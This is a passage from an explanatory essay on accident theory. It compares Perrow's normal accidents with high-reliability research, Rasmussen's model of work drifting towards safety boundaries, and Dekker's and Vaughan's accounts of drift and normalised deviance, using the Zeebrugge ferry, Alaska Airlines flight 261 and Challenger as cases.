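The remaining disagreement is about how often owners will choose the safer design. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though they admit that tightly coupled ones are often more efficient. Perrow expects owners to choose efficiency. In his account, American electricity companies scaled up a small naval reactor to an unsafe size because large plants produced cheaper power. An accident may therefore be unavoidable in a plant as built, even though engineers could have designed a safer one.

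The critics argue that the Berkeley group's examples were too easy. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, limited handovers between them and left wide gaps between aircraft, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes, and a junior sailor can safely stop a landing because there is little other traffic at sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report near misses of this kind.

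La Porte and Consolini had also written that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. People cannot know this much about an interactively complex system. If the examples are loosely coupled and well understood, Perrow would have expected them to be safe.

The critics also doubt that other organisations could copy the shared goals. Landing aircraft safely is the whole purpose of a peacetime exercise, whereas most organisations have purposes other than safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA's managers said safety came first, but they gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the space station.

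The Berkeley group has some good replies to its critics. Rochlin and colleagues wrote in 1987 that nobody on or off a carrier could know every task, so the group's members disagreed about how much people knew. The organisation also creates some of the loose coupling itself, since aircraft stay far apart only as long as controllers keep them apart. The critics' list of cases also omits Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant of the kind Perrow considered most dangerous.

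Both Perrow and the Berkeley group tend to assume that accidents begin with a failure, but nothing had failed on the Mars Polar Lander when its software shut off the engines too early. Leveson's alternative, STAMP, attributes accidents to inadequate control instead.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers have no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so each side can usually explain away the other's cases. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have placed some industries on his chart according to how many system accidents they seemed to have. If he did, those industries' positions on the chart cannot explain their accidents.

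Perrow's chart predicts only system accidents, his term for accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions. Leveson and colleagues object that the chart does not fit actual accident rates. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous corner but have very few accidents, while mining is in a safer region and has always been dangerous. However, Perrow attributes most mining accidents to single, preventable failures, which fall outside his prediction.

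This reply makes the theory hard to refute if people classify accidents only after they happen. A review of *Normal Accidents* in MIT Technology Review (2000) claimed that the Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and *Exxon Valdez* disasters had perfectly confirmed Perrow's warnings. But Perrow says that none of the four was a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

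A clean record at one organisation proves little either. Suppose that each plant of a certain type has one chance in a thousand per year of a serious accident. The probability that a single plant runs for thirty years without one is

$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.97.$$

If 400 plants have about twelve serious accidents between them over some period, researchers who visit one of those plants will almost certainly find that it had none. Perrow was writing about whole classes of system and the Berkeley group about single organisations, so both could be right about the same industry.

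Researchers could better test Perrow's theory by rating the designs of individual plants before looking at their accident records. They should compare only plants with similar hazards, because even a very complex plant cannot poison a city if it handles nothing toxic. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants in 1999 and that their results supported him. Without such measurements, people can badly misjudge coupling. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring down one system after another. Many computers did fail, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

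The Berkeley group also needs to compare reliable organisations with less reliable ones. Roberts concedes that most research in this tradition still begins by choosing organisations that seem highly reliable, so it cannot show whether organisations with bad records have the same habits. Researchers would have to measure those habits in many organisations doing similar work, then wait to see which ones had accidents. The carrier that lost two weeks of preparation comes closest to an experiment, because observers saw more risk when the crew had trained less than usual. But it was only one ship, and the observers already believed in the value of training.

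## How everyday pressures push work towards the limits of safety

When the US Navy cut two weeks from a carrier's preparation period, it was trying to save money, and observers saw the risks rise. Jens Rasmussen thought that large accidents usually grow out of ordinary decisions like this one. Rasmussen pointed to court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. In his reading, none of these disasters was a coincidence of independent failures. Each organisation had moved steadily towards an accident under pressure to keep costs down in a competitive market. (Chernobyl is an odd example, since a Soviet power station had no competitors.)

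Perrow blamed Bhopal and Chernobyl on large, avoidable mistakes. Rasmussen wanted to explain why competent people make them. His 1997 model describes how instructions and information pass through a society, and how everyday work shifts when that communication is inadequate.

### Levels that change at different speeds

In Rasmussen's diagram, instructions travel down through the levels from government to the hazardous process. Suppose a parliament requires ferries to be seaworthy. A regulator turns the law into regulations on doors and stability, and a ferry company turns those into a policy. Managers turn the policy into timetables and duty rosters, and the crew close the doors. At each step, people add details that those above them could not have known.

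Decisions pass down from government to crew, and information has to travel back up. The crew keep logs, managers review operations, the company reports incidents, regulators analyse accidents, and public opinion reaches the government. *Designing System Reforms*, an article on turning accident analyses into prevention, calls this two-way exchange vertical integration. People can lose control of the process if decisions at the top don't affect practice at the bottom, or if information from the bottom doesn't affect those decisions.

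Law can lag years behind technology. In the United States, regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules, and by then a company might have replaced the equipment they described. American lawmakers therefore added a "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but lets them decide how. Rasmussen saw this as a move from open-loop to closed-loop control, because people who know the workplace now write the detailed rules. But critics worried that the clause was too loose to enforce, so agencies began to demand documents showing how each company complied.

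Every level also faces outside pressure. Elections and public opinion affect governments, markets affect companies, and changes in education affect what staff can do. After the fire on the ferry *Scandinavian Star*, a marine safety official said that ships might become less safe because banks and investors were increasingly running them. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, map the conflicts that investigators had found behind tanker and ferry accidents. When the shipping market slumped in the 1980s, competition weakened the insurers and national authorities that should have kept standards up. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which certify that ships are soundly built. Shipyards relied on established practice while the technology was changing, and captains received too little guidance.

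### Three boundaries and two gradients

Instructions never settle every detail of a job. A ferry crew can load lorries in a different order, check the doors at a different point or divide the duties differently, and still arrive on time. Rasmussen pictured these possibilities as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company goes bankrupt. Beyond the second, the crew have more work than they can keep up with. Beyond the third, the boundary of safe operation, a change in how they work can trigger an accident.

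Conditions vary from day to day. When a lorry arrives late or a colleague is ill, people adjust how they work. Rasmussen compared these small changes to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But the changes don't stay random, because people notice which ways of working are easier, and managers let them know which are cheaper. He called these influences the effort gradient and the cost gradient. The effort gradient pushes work away from the workload boundary and the cost gradient pushes it away from bankruptcy, so together they make it migrate towards the boundary of safe operation.

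Work can move towards the limits of safety without anyone deciding to take a risk. People who know a job well rarely stop to analyse it. They choose between familiar options using just enough information to tell them apart. In his field studies, Rasmussen found it hard to identify separate decisions.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Rasmussen's own, shows how the random changes and the gradients combine. Suppose that a crew start 100 units from the boundary and that the net push towards it is 0.4 units a week. The mean time to reach it is

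$$\frac{100}{0.4} = 250 \text{ weeks},$$

or nearly five years. Suppose also that random changes move the crew back and forth with a standard deviation of 2 units a week. The chance that they reach the boundary within 250 weeks is then about 56%. With the same random changes and no push, it is about 0.2%. In this example, variation alone is nearly harmless, but a push too small for anyone to notice in a single week makes an accident likely within a few years.

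A safety campaign that halves the push doubles the mean time to reach the boundary to 500 weeks and cuts the chance of reaching it within 250 weeks to about 8%. This is a large benefit, but the crew still move towards the boundary. If the campaign lasts only one year, they end it 10.4 units closer instead of 20.8. They would cover the difference in 26 weeks at the old rate, so the campaign delays the accident by half a year.

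### How safeguards hide the movement

Designers in hazardous industries use defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards against the same accident. This makes it harder for people to notice that they are getting close to an accident, because if someone neglects one safeguard, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Neglecting it saves time every day and seems harmless. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time.

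Each person's safe limit also depends on what others have done. As another invented example, suppose that a dangerous error occurs ten times a year, and that three people independently check for it. Each check misses one error in ten, so all three miss about

$$10 \times 0.1^3 = 0.01$$

errors a year, which means one accident a century. If one person stops checking, the rate rises to one accident in ten years. If a second person stops as well, it rises to one a year. The two people have taken the same shortcut, but the second one adds ten times as much risk as the first. If they work in different departments, neither may know about the other.

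The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* fits this description closely. Rasmussen's tree of the causes of her capsizing at Zeebrugge covers six separate areas of responsibility: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. In one part of the tree, heavy equipment added by the shipyard, excessive lorry loads and excessive passenger numbers made the ship less stable. In another, the company had transferred her to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew, who were also short of time, had to change how they docked.

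People in each of these areas were trying to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect. A port manager who worried about the ramp, for example, had no reason to know about the extra weight from the shipyard. Together, their decisions had made the ship vulnerable before the crewman fell asleep.

Rasmussen concluded from such cases that if some extra safety measure had prevented the final trigger, something else would very likely have caused the accident at another time. This is convincing if the measure is replacing a sleepy crewman, but less so if it is an indicator light in the wheelhouse, which would have warned every captain on every later voyage if the doors were open, whoever had forgotten them. The ship would still have been overloaded and short of time, but much less likely to sail with its doors open.

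### Drawing an accident by level

Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, of the University of Karlstad in Sweden, developed the AcciMap, a diagram for recording accidents in this way. The sequence of physical events runs across the lower part, and arrows connect it to decisions at higher levels. Rasmussen's example is a tanker lorry that went into a ditch and spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The bottom of the diagram shows the snow, a narrow road and a roadside boulder that helped to rupture the tank. The next level up shows the driver's speed and the company's delivery schedule, and higher levels show the road-maintenance budget and the regulations on tank design and dangerous goods.

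Rasmussen's 1997 article has no AcciMap of the *Herald*, but the causes already described fit its levels:

| Level | Factors in the Zeebrugge accident |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | Laws that lagged behind changes in ships (a general finding about shipping, not specific to this accident) |
| Harbour and customers | A loading ramp unsuited to the ship; excessive lorry loads |
| Company | Transfer to Zeebrugge; time pressure; standing orders; excessive passenger numbers |
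| Events and people's actions | Crew fill the ballast tanks; first officer leaves early; crewman sleeps; ship sails with doors open; water floods the car deck |
| Equipment | Extra weight; no indicator light; no dividers on the car deck |

A full AcciMap would also have arrows showing which factor contributed to which. Unlike a simple chain, it lets a reader see several people who could have acted differently, at levels where a change would affect more than one ship.

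The method has limits. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen with the theory of migration and with first combining social and technical systems in one engineering model, but points out that he still built the model on chains of events. The analyst also has to decide how far up to trace the causes, as in root-cause analysis. An AcciMap drawn after an accident contains only the decisions that contributed to it. The company may have made many similar savings that hurt nobody, and without counting those it is impossible to tell how dangerous such savings usually are.

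### A later version and a simulation

In his diagram, Rasmussen was describing people moving around in a space of possible ways to work, as Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) notes. A ferry company has hundreds of such people, each with a slightly different boundary. This is not obvious from the diagram, which looks like a map of a whole system with one point for its current state.

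Rasmussen and the physician Richard Cook simplified this in *Going Solid* (2005), which uses a single operating point for an entire organisation such as a hospital. The point moves constantly, and the hospital is stable if the movements are small. Rasmussen's 1997 diagram already had a second line, short of the real boundary, to show where people perceive the limit to be. The gap between the two is a margin for error. In the later version, a similar line marks the margin of safety, and crossing it produces a near miss.

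A hospital "goes solid" when it has used up its spare capacity, so that a small event in one place disrupts work far away. For example, if every bed is full, a patient whose ride home is late can delay an operation on another floor. This is Perrow's tight coupling, but here managers have created it gradually by removing inefficiency. A hospital can therefore get closer to an accident even if its doctors and nurses work as they did before.

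Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation, described in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017). They used system dynamics, which represents a system as quantities that build up or run down, linked by feedback loops. In their simulation, pressure to improve performance makes the accepted boundary drift, and the organisation can end up "flirting with the margin", where the risk of a catastrophe is very high. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisations behaved as Rasmussen and others had described, and further experiments suggested some ways to make them safer.

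This is useful because a simulation can reveal a contradiction that is easy to miss in a verbal theory. Morrison and Wears showed that the forces Rasmussen described are enough to produce the movement he described. But they built those forces into the simulation, so their results can't show that the forces are as strong in real hospitals or shipping companies as in the simulation, or that no other forces counteract them.

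### Three remedies

Rasmussen expected that if the margin between normal work and the boundary were widened to make work safer, people would use up much of the extra room. He cites research on separate cycle paths and on anti-lock car brakes, including a 1986 brake study by Aschenbrenner and colleagues, in which people adapted in ways that offset the improvement. For example, a driver who trusts the brakes can drive faster or brake later.

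The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such results by risk homeostasis, the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive constant. Taylor thought drivers speed up when the road becomes too easy, because they want to keep their arousal constant. Rasmussen doubted that people respond to anything as abstract as risk. He thought drivers stay close to the point where they would lose control, and judge where that point is by how the car handles.

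If he was right, people can use up a safety margin only if they can feel it or if it saves them something. A driver can feel that new brakes are better. A ferry crew would hardly notice dividers on the car deck until water came in, so the dividers would probably not make them careless. Managers, though, might be tempted to load more lorries. Margins can therefore still be worth adding despite compensation, but there is reason to ask who will notice them.

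Rasmussen warned that if people compensate fully for a safety improvement, safety depends on how well they can recover once they cross the boundary and begin to lose control. A driver who uses good brakes to go faster has less time to recover when the tyres lose their grip. An improvement that makes the loss of control more sudden can leave people worse off.

Campaigns for a better safety culture push against these everyday pressures, creating what Rasmussen called a counter-gradient. He thought they worked only while they lasted, because the pressure of the work never stops. He expected further large improvements to require changes to whatever shapes behaviour in each workplace. The indicator light is one such change. It lets the captain check the doors without effort, so the effort gradient no longer works against safety.

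Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible, and let people practise working near it. He thought this could also make work more efficient, because operating close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

In a nuclear or chemical plant, engineers can find much of the boundary in advance. Before the plant opens, they calculate the probability of an accident based on assumptions, such as that staff will test a backup pump every month. Rasmussen wanted these assumptions to become explicit limits for the people running the plant, so that a missed test would count as crossing a limit even if nothing had gone wrong. He complained that engineers wrote such analyses mostly to get new plants approved and rarely for use in daily operation.

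The boundary is harder to identify on a ferry or a building site, and Rasmussen admitted that how to do so was still a research problem. A visible boundary also has to be up to date. In the example of the three checks, a limit that was right for one person becomes wrong once a colleague in another department stops checking. People outside the organisation may sometimes notice such changes sooner than its staff. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* argues that this is true of patients, and that their reports could help hospitals detect drift.

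### How good is the evidence?

Rasmussen's model is persuasive partly because almost everyone has seen work change in this way, but the court reports he relied on all concern disasters. Most companies are under pressure to cut costs, and most of those have no disaster in a given decade, so his argument needs evidence about them too. If an organisation goes fifty years without an accident, a supporter can say it has not reached the boundary yet, and nobody can refute this without knowing where the boundary is.

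Often nobody knows where the limit of safety lies until an accident happens. A near miss is a useful but ambiguous clue, since it may mean that the margin was too thin or that it was just wide enough. Dekker later built on Rasmussen's model to explain how organisations come to accept thinner and thinner margins.

The pressures are hard to measure as well. The calculation above used a push of 0.4 units a week, but nobody has defined the unit. A company can count overtime hours and late departures without knowing how much either moves it towards an accident. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why measurement is difficult even in software, where records are plentiful. Many useful signals, such as how engineers divide their effort, are shares of a total. If one share rises, another must fall, so a harmless change of priorities can look like growing danger. Software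 components also change so often that a monitoring system may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to catch occurs. Krasnovsky proposes a way to deal with both problems but has not yet shown that it works in the field.

The model also can't be used to predict which organisations will resist the pressure. Rasmussen admired the learning that the Berkeley group had found on aircraft carriers, but he didn't say how much learning would offset a given amount of cost pressure. A navy in peacetime has no competitors, so the carriers may have faced less pressure than a ferry company does.

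Direct field measurements of migration are scarce. Rasmussen and Svedung include a detailed field study of a warehouse, which counts delivery errors and tracks the effect of a new routine for passing complaints back to staff. This comes close to testing whether feedback changes everyday work, but the frequency of wrong deliveries gives little indication of how close the work is to a disaster. The studies of brakes and cycle paths observed people adapting to a known change, which supports one part of the theory, but they did not follow an organisation for years as it moved towards an accident.

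A better test would start with workplaces where engineers already know the limit. Researchers could record how often staff at many similar plants skip the tests that the safety analysis assumes, and compare plants that had budget cuts with plants that did not. If Rasmussen was right, staff should skip more tests over the years, and the increase should be faster at plants with budget cuts. Researchers could do this without waiting for an accident, and they would also learn which plants had avoided an increase under the same pressure.

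## Drift into failure and the normalisation of deviance

Sidney Dekker, a human factors specialist then working at Linköping in Sweden, used the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261 to explain drift into failure, a slow movement towards an accident through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. Rasmussen could rarely put dates and figures on the small savings that came before an accident, but both are available for this crash.

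Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83, was flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco on 31 January 2000 when it crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2002), attributes the crash to worn threads on a nut in the tail. The nut fits on a vertical screw, the jackscrew, and movement between the two tilts the horizontal stabiliser, which controls whether the nose points up or down. The threads carry about 5,000 pounds in flight. The nut's metal is softer than the screw's, so the nut wears first, and it wears quickly without grease. Alaska's mechanics had not greased it enough. The threads gave way, and the pilots lost control.

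### From 700 flight hours to 2,550

In the mid-1960s, engineers at Douglas specified greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours for the DC-9, from which the MD-80 series descends. By 2000 Alaska greased its jackscrews about every 2,550 hours. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traces the steps in between, but his figures differ from the airline's maintenance records for one year:

| Year | Dekker's figure (hours) | Airline's records (hours) | Change, from the records |
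|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 700 | |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 500 | × 0.7 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 1,000 | × 2.0 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1,200 | × 1.2 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1,600 | × 1.3 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 2,550 | × 1.6 |

In Dekker's figures, no step after 1985 multiplied the interval by more than about 1.6, but together the steps multiplied it by 3.6. The records show, however, that the airline shortened the interval to 500 hours in 1987 and doubled it the next year, so one of the steps was not small. From its low point in 1987, the interval grew just over fivefold. Dekker's starting point of 300 hours also makes the drift look longer than it was for Alaska, because Douglas's maintenance documents for airlines recommended 600 to 900 hours.

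Mechanics also measured the play between the nut and the screw, and had to replace both if it exceeded 0.040 inch. Alaska made this check every 5,000 flight hours in 1985, about every 6,400 in 1988 and about every 9,550 in 1996, which is 1.9 times the 1985 interval. Dekker gives the starting interval as 2,500 hours, but that was the interval between major inspections, and Alaska measured the play at every other one. Part of the last increase was an accidental result of scheduling the checks by months. The airline lengthened the interval from 26 to 30 months, or 15%, but its aircraft were by then flying about 30% more hours a month, and a nut wears with use.

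The two sets of extensions made each other more dangerous. MD-80 operators reported average wear of 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours in 1991, and laboratory tests later suggested that a dry nut wears about ten times as fast as a greased one. The nut from flight 261 had lost about 90% of its thread thickness, or roughly 0.116 inch. Suppose that a nut passes a check right at the limit and then runs dry. It will reach the same condition after about

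$$\frac{0.116 - 0.040}{0.013} \times 1{,}000 \approx 5{,}800 \text{ flight hours}.$$

Mechanics who check every 5,000 hours will find the wear in time, but those who check every 6,400 hours may not, and those who check every 9,550 hours almost certainly won't. This calculation is rough because wear does not happen at a constant rate, but it suggests that Alaska Airlines may have passed the boundary of safe operation as early as 1988, twelve years before the crash.

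The accident aircraft had its last wear check in Oakland in September 1997. The first reading was exactly 0.040 inch, and the day shift planned to replace the nut, but the airline had none in stock. Three days later another shift repeated the check, got 0.033 inch five times in a row and cleared the aircraft. Alaska's only tool for the check was apparently home-made, and in later tests similar tools sometimes read up to 0.005 inch too low. The next check was due in March 2000. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's limit of 7,200 hours between checks, its mechanics would have measured the nut again at least 1,800 flight hours before it failed.

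### How the drift happened

*Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, a reader's notes on the 2011 book, lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to early decisions, uncertain technology, and protective bodies that contribute to the drift.

Scarcity is easy to understand in this case, because an aircraft on the ground earns nothing, and greasing every 300 hours could have grounded each one every few weeks. Direct evidence of it is limited, however. During the Oakland inspection, a lead mechanic wrote "PANIC" beside a note about ordering parts and added that Tuesday's departure looked doubtful. This is evidence of deadline pressure in one hangar, but it doesn't explain why managers lengthened the intervals, and investigators never discovered what justification the airline had offered in 1988, 1991 or 1994.

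The early decision, made in the 1960s, was to give the DC-9 one jackscrew, where the older DC-8 had two. A tube running through the jackscrew served as a backup, but on flight 261 the tube failed too. With this design, one unlubricated nut could bring down an aircraft thirty years later.

The technology was uncertain because nobody knew how fast the nuts would wear. Douglas had expected them to last 30,000 hours, but soon after the DC-9 entered service, airlines reported that six nuts were wearing about six times faster than expected. Douglas hardened the screws and introduced the wear check. There were more reports of early wear in 1984 and 1990. Even so, mechanics did not have to record measurements that were within limits, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer could track how a particular nut was wearing.

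The clearest support for Dekker comes from the conduct of the bodies that were meant to protect passengers. A board of regulators, manufacturers and airlines extended the recommended greasing interval to 3,600 hours as part of a package of changes. Its members did not consider the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours or consult the manufacturer's design engineers, who did not know about the change. Alaska then showed the new recommendation to its inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, who accepted the airline's 1996 extension to about 2,550 hours. The request must have looked cautious to him, because the manufacturer allowed 3,600.

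Dekker calls this local rationality, meaning that people do what makes sense to them given what they know, the pressures on them and the norms around them. The interval could end up where it did without anyone in this chain of decisions being lazy or reckless.

### Why the savings are easier to see

Dekker also points out that people get much better information about what they save than about how much safety they give up. At Alaska's rate of flying in the late 1990s, greasing a jackscrew every 2,550 flight hours instead of every 500 meant doing the job once or twice a year rather than seven or eight times. The manufacturer estimated that each greasing takes about 4.5 hours of labour, so the airline saved about 28 hours a year on each aircraft, and a manager could see this saving in the next schedule.

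The added risk was invisible. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extension raises an airline's annual risk of a fatal crash from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The chance of ten years without a crash falls only from 99% to 90%. Ten years without a crash are therefore almost no evidence that the risk is the lower of the two, but a manager who sees them will probably feel reassured.

An engineer could also have reasonably read the wear figures from 1991 as evidence that longer greasing intervals did no harm. DC-9 operators greased their jackscrews every 1,329 hours on average and reported slightly less wear than MD-80 operators, who greased theirs every 804 hours. But these were different models, and an average can hide one badly worn nut.

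Rasmussen explained what pushes work towards the boundary. Dekker adds that every uneventful step changes what people regard as normal, and they measure the next step from there. Alaska Airlines required jackscrews to be greased every 500 hours in 1987 and every 1,600 hours in 1995, so one that had gone 1,500 hours without grease would have been 1,000 hours overdue in 1987 but within the limit in 1995. A mechanic in 1995 would have had no reason to report it, which limits what incident reports can reveal.

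### The Challenger O-rings

Dekker drew on the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied a similar process at NASA. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had a primary and a backup rubber O-ring to hold the gas in.

Engineers had worried about these joints since the late 1970s. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring, which nobody had expected. In an interview in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes what followed. Engineers tested the ring and thought they understood the cause. The next launch went well, but the erosion came back a few launches later. NASA waived its requirements for the rings because the backup ring had held, and minor erosion became acceptable. The worst erosion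 so far came next, but the joint still did not fail, so engineers began to work on the problem without much urgency. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added heat-resistant putty to the joints, and the shuttle's safe returns made their repairs look effective. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but had too little data to persuade the managers.

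Each round followed the same course. Engineers found damage, NASA formally recorded it as a possible danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The weakness was that people judged new damage against what they had accepted last time instead of against the original design. Vaughan named this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm becomes accepted after repeated use without incident.

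Vaughan's later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why able engineers were not alarmed. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Some were weak, because they arose in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur. Others became routine, and people took the repetition as proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Funding depended on keeping to the launch schedule, which left little time to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. NASA's four-tier review before each flight was open and adversarial, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' analysis and so tended to ratify it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, although everyone knew about the O-ring damage and nobody was hiding it.

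This openness separates what happened at NASA from rule-breaking for gain. A haulage firm that falsifies its drivers' hours knows the rule, breaks it to make money and hides the breach. NASA's waivers were a formal procedure with its own paperwork, though the presidential commission on *Challenger* took them for similar misconduct, a reckless disregard of requirements. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes coming to suspect that the decisions were "not calculated deviance and wrongdoing" but normal to the people inside. The threat of prosecution, which may stop the haulage firm, won't stop engineers who believe they are following the rules.

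Normalisation of deviance is also narrower than drift, because it requires people to see a deviation repeatedly and persuade themselves to accept it, as NASA's engineers did. Alaska Airlines drifted even though it seems to have had no warning about that particular nut apart from the 0.040-inch reading in Oakland.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept that too. The investigating board concluded that the organisational causes of the *Challenger* disaster were still in place. This strongly supports Vaughan's account, although the board's view was not independent of hers, because she worked on its staff.

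### Is drift only visible afterwards?

Anyone who works backwards from a crash will find a series of steps leading to it. Dekker largely accepts this in his 2011 book. According to *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, he calls drift a construct that can be applied only in retrospect or, at most, by an outsider, and holds that people inside the organisation cannot see it.

Dekker concedes too much to the view that drift is invisible until the crash. In 1996 anybody who compared Alaska Airlines' maintenance schedule with the old Douglas documents could have seen that mechanics were greasing the jackscrew about a third as often as Douglas had first advised. They could not have known how close this brought the airline to an accident, but the direction of the change was plain. Dekker himself suggests asking people in other departments what each small step might mean for safety, and hiring outsiders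 who are not yet used to local habits, which would help only if people could detect some drift before a crash.

The objection that many organisations take the same steps without harm is harder to answer. Alaska's interval between wear checks was only the second longest among operators of this family of aircraft. After the crash, the FAA ordered inspections of every MD-80, and AVM Magazine reports that they found two more severely worn nuts, both at Alaska. The airline had more than thirty of these aircraft, and most of their nuts were in good condition despite the long intervals.

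The bad ones probably differed in the greasing itself. The passage through which mechanics should have pumped fresh grease into the accident nut held only a dry, clay-like residue. The mechanic who last did the job, in San Francisco, thought it took about an hour, and he had also greased one of the other two aircraft. AVM Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy* recalls that John Goglia, a member of the NTSB, wrote, "This was a maintenance accident". This is compatible with Dekker's argument, because poor greasing started the rapid wear and the long intervals let it continue until the nut failed. But the extensions were not enough to cause an accident by themselves, so judging their danger would mean counting the harmless ones too, as with the cost savings in an AcciMap. Vaughan notes a related problem at NASA, where after *Columbia* people tended to overlook the mistakes that the reforms after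 *Challenger* had prevented.

Airlines have good reason to lengthen some maintenance intervals as they gain experience, so a theory of drift must distinguish rules relaxed through learning from rules relaxed through carelessness. The investigators suggested a way to do this when they recommended that airlines support each change to a critical task with technical data on that task. They did not count an absence of trouble as data. Alaska's 1996 extension fails this test because the airline never examined the jackscrew check separately, although it reviewed the records of five aircraft and noticed two greasing jobs that it should not postpone.

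### Is drift an excuse?

Alaska Airlines broke maintenance rules, even if Dekker is right that "No rules were violated, no laws broken" in lengthening the intervals between wear checks. In 1997 the airline switched to a different grease without the approvals that its own procedures required, although investigators concluded that the new grease had not caused the wear. At least one greasing of the accident aircraft, and probably more, was missed or done badly.

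The members of the NTSB blamed Alaska Airlines and the FAA for the Flight 261 crash rather than treating it as the product of normal work. *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (The Seattle Times, 2002) reports that the acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said the FAA "failed miserably", and that relatives of the dead applauded her. The board found that the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years.

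Dekker replies that finding faults gives people something to fix but does not explain why nobody saw the faults at the time. He argues that complexity should end the belief in an easy answer about who is responsible, though he does not claim that it settles the question. His argument is fair but limited. The San Francisco mechanic worked from a lift truck, often at night and sometimes in the rain, reaching through openings barely large enough for a hand. Replacing him would not have changed these conditions, as Reason warned.

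Local rationality is a weaker defence for the regulator. It may explain why the FAA's inspector accepted the extension, but passengers rely on a regulator to check what an airline's managers cannot see or would prefer not to. If the inspector lacked the information to do so, it is reasonable to ask who should have provided it. A systemic explanation can lengthen the list of responsible people. The *Columbia* board, for example, held that the White House and Congress had contributed to the accident through the budgets and schedules they imposed.

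### What drives it, and how would anyone know?

Dekker's five features of drift would fit almost any airline, including those that never crash. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify in advance which organisations are drifting dangerously and then follow them. Studies that begin with an accident cannot do this because they select organisations after the failure has occurred.

*Drift and Vulnerability in a Complex Technical System* (Wackers and Kørte, 2003) describes an example of drift. On 8 September 1997 a helicopter crashed on its way to the Norne oil field off Norway, killing all 12 people on board. It carried a system that monitored vibrations for signs of mechanical failure. The sensor directly over the part that broke had been out of order for two months. A neighbouring sensor had picked up a trend, but engineers could find it only by retrieving the data by hand, and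 they normally waited for automatic alerts. Manufacturers and oil companies had pushed the system into use before trials showed that it could detect a developing failure, and maintenance staff had grown used to its unreliable output.

The safeguard itself had drifted, much as Dekker would expect. But Wackers and Kørte chose the case because of the crash, and they also mention a safety study which estimated that the average risk of North Sea helicopter flights in the 1990s was about half the earlier level. The study identified these monitoring systems as the largest contributor to the improvement between 1990 and 1998. An industry can become safer overall while one of its safeguards deteriorates, but an account that works backwards from a single accident will include only the deterioration.

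Dekker described the mechanism of drift more exactly using Leveson's idea that accidents result from a loss of control. In those terms, a greasing interval is a constraint on how the airline may operate, and drift occurs when people gradually loosen such constraints without feedback about the effect. An engineer can then answer questions before a crash, such as who enforces the interval and what they measure. For the jackscrew, the missing feedback was a written record of wear. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to grease the screw every 650 hours, measure the play every 2,000 hours and record the result.

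## Accidents as failures of control: Leveson's model

In Leveson's terms, the FAA's order after the Alaska Airlines crash repaired a control loop. Analysts using her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), look for faults in such loops, whether or not any part broke.

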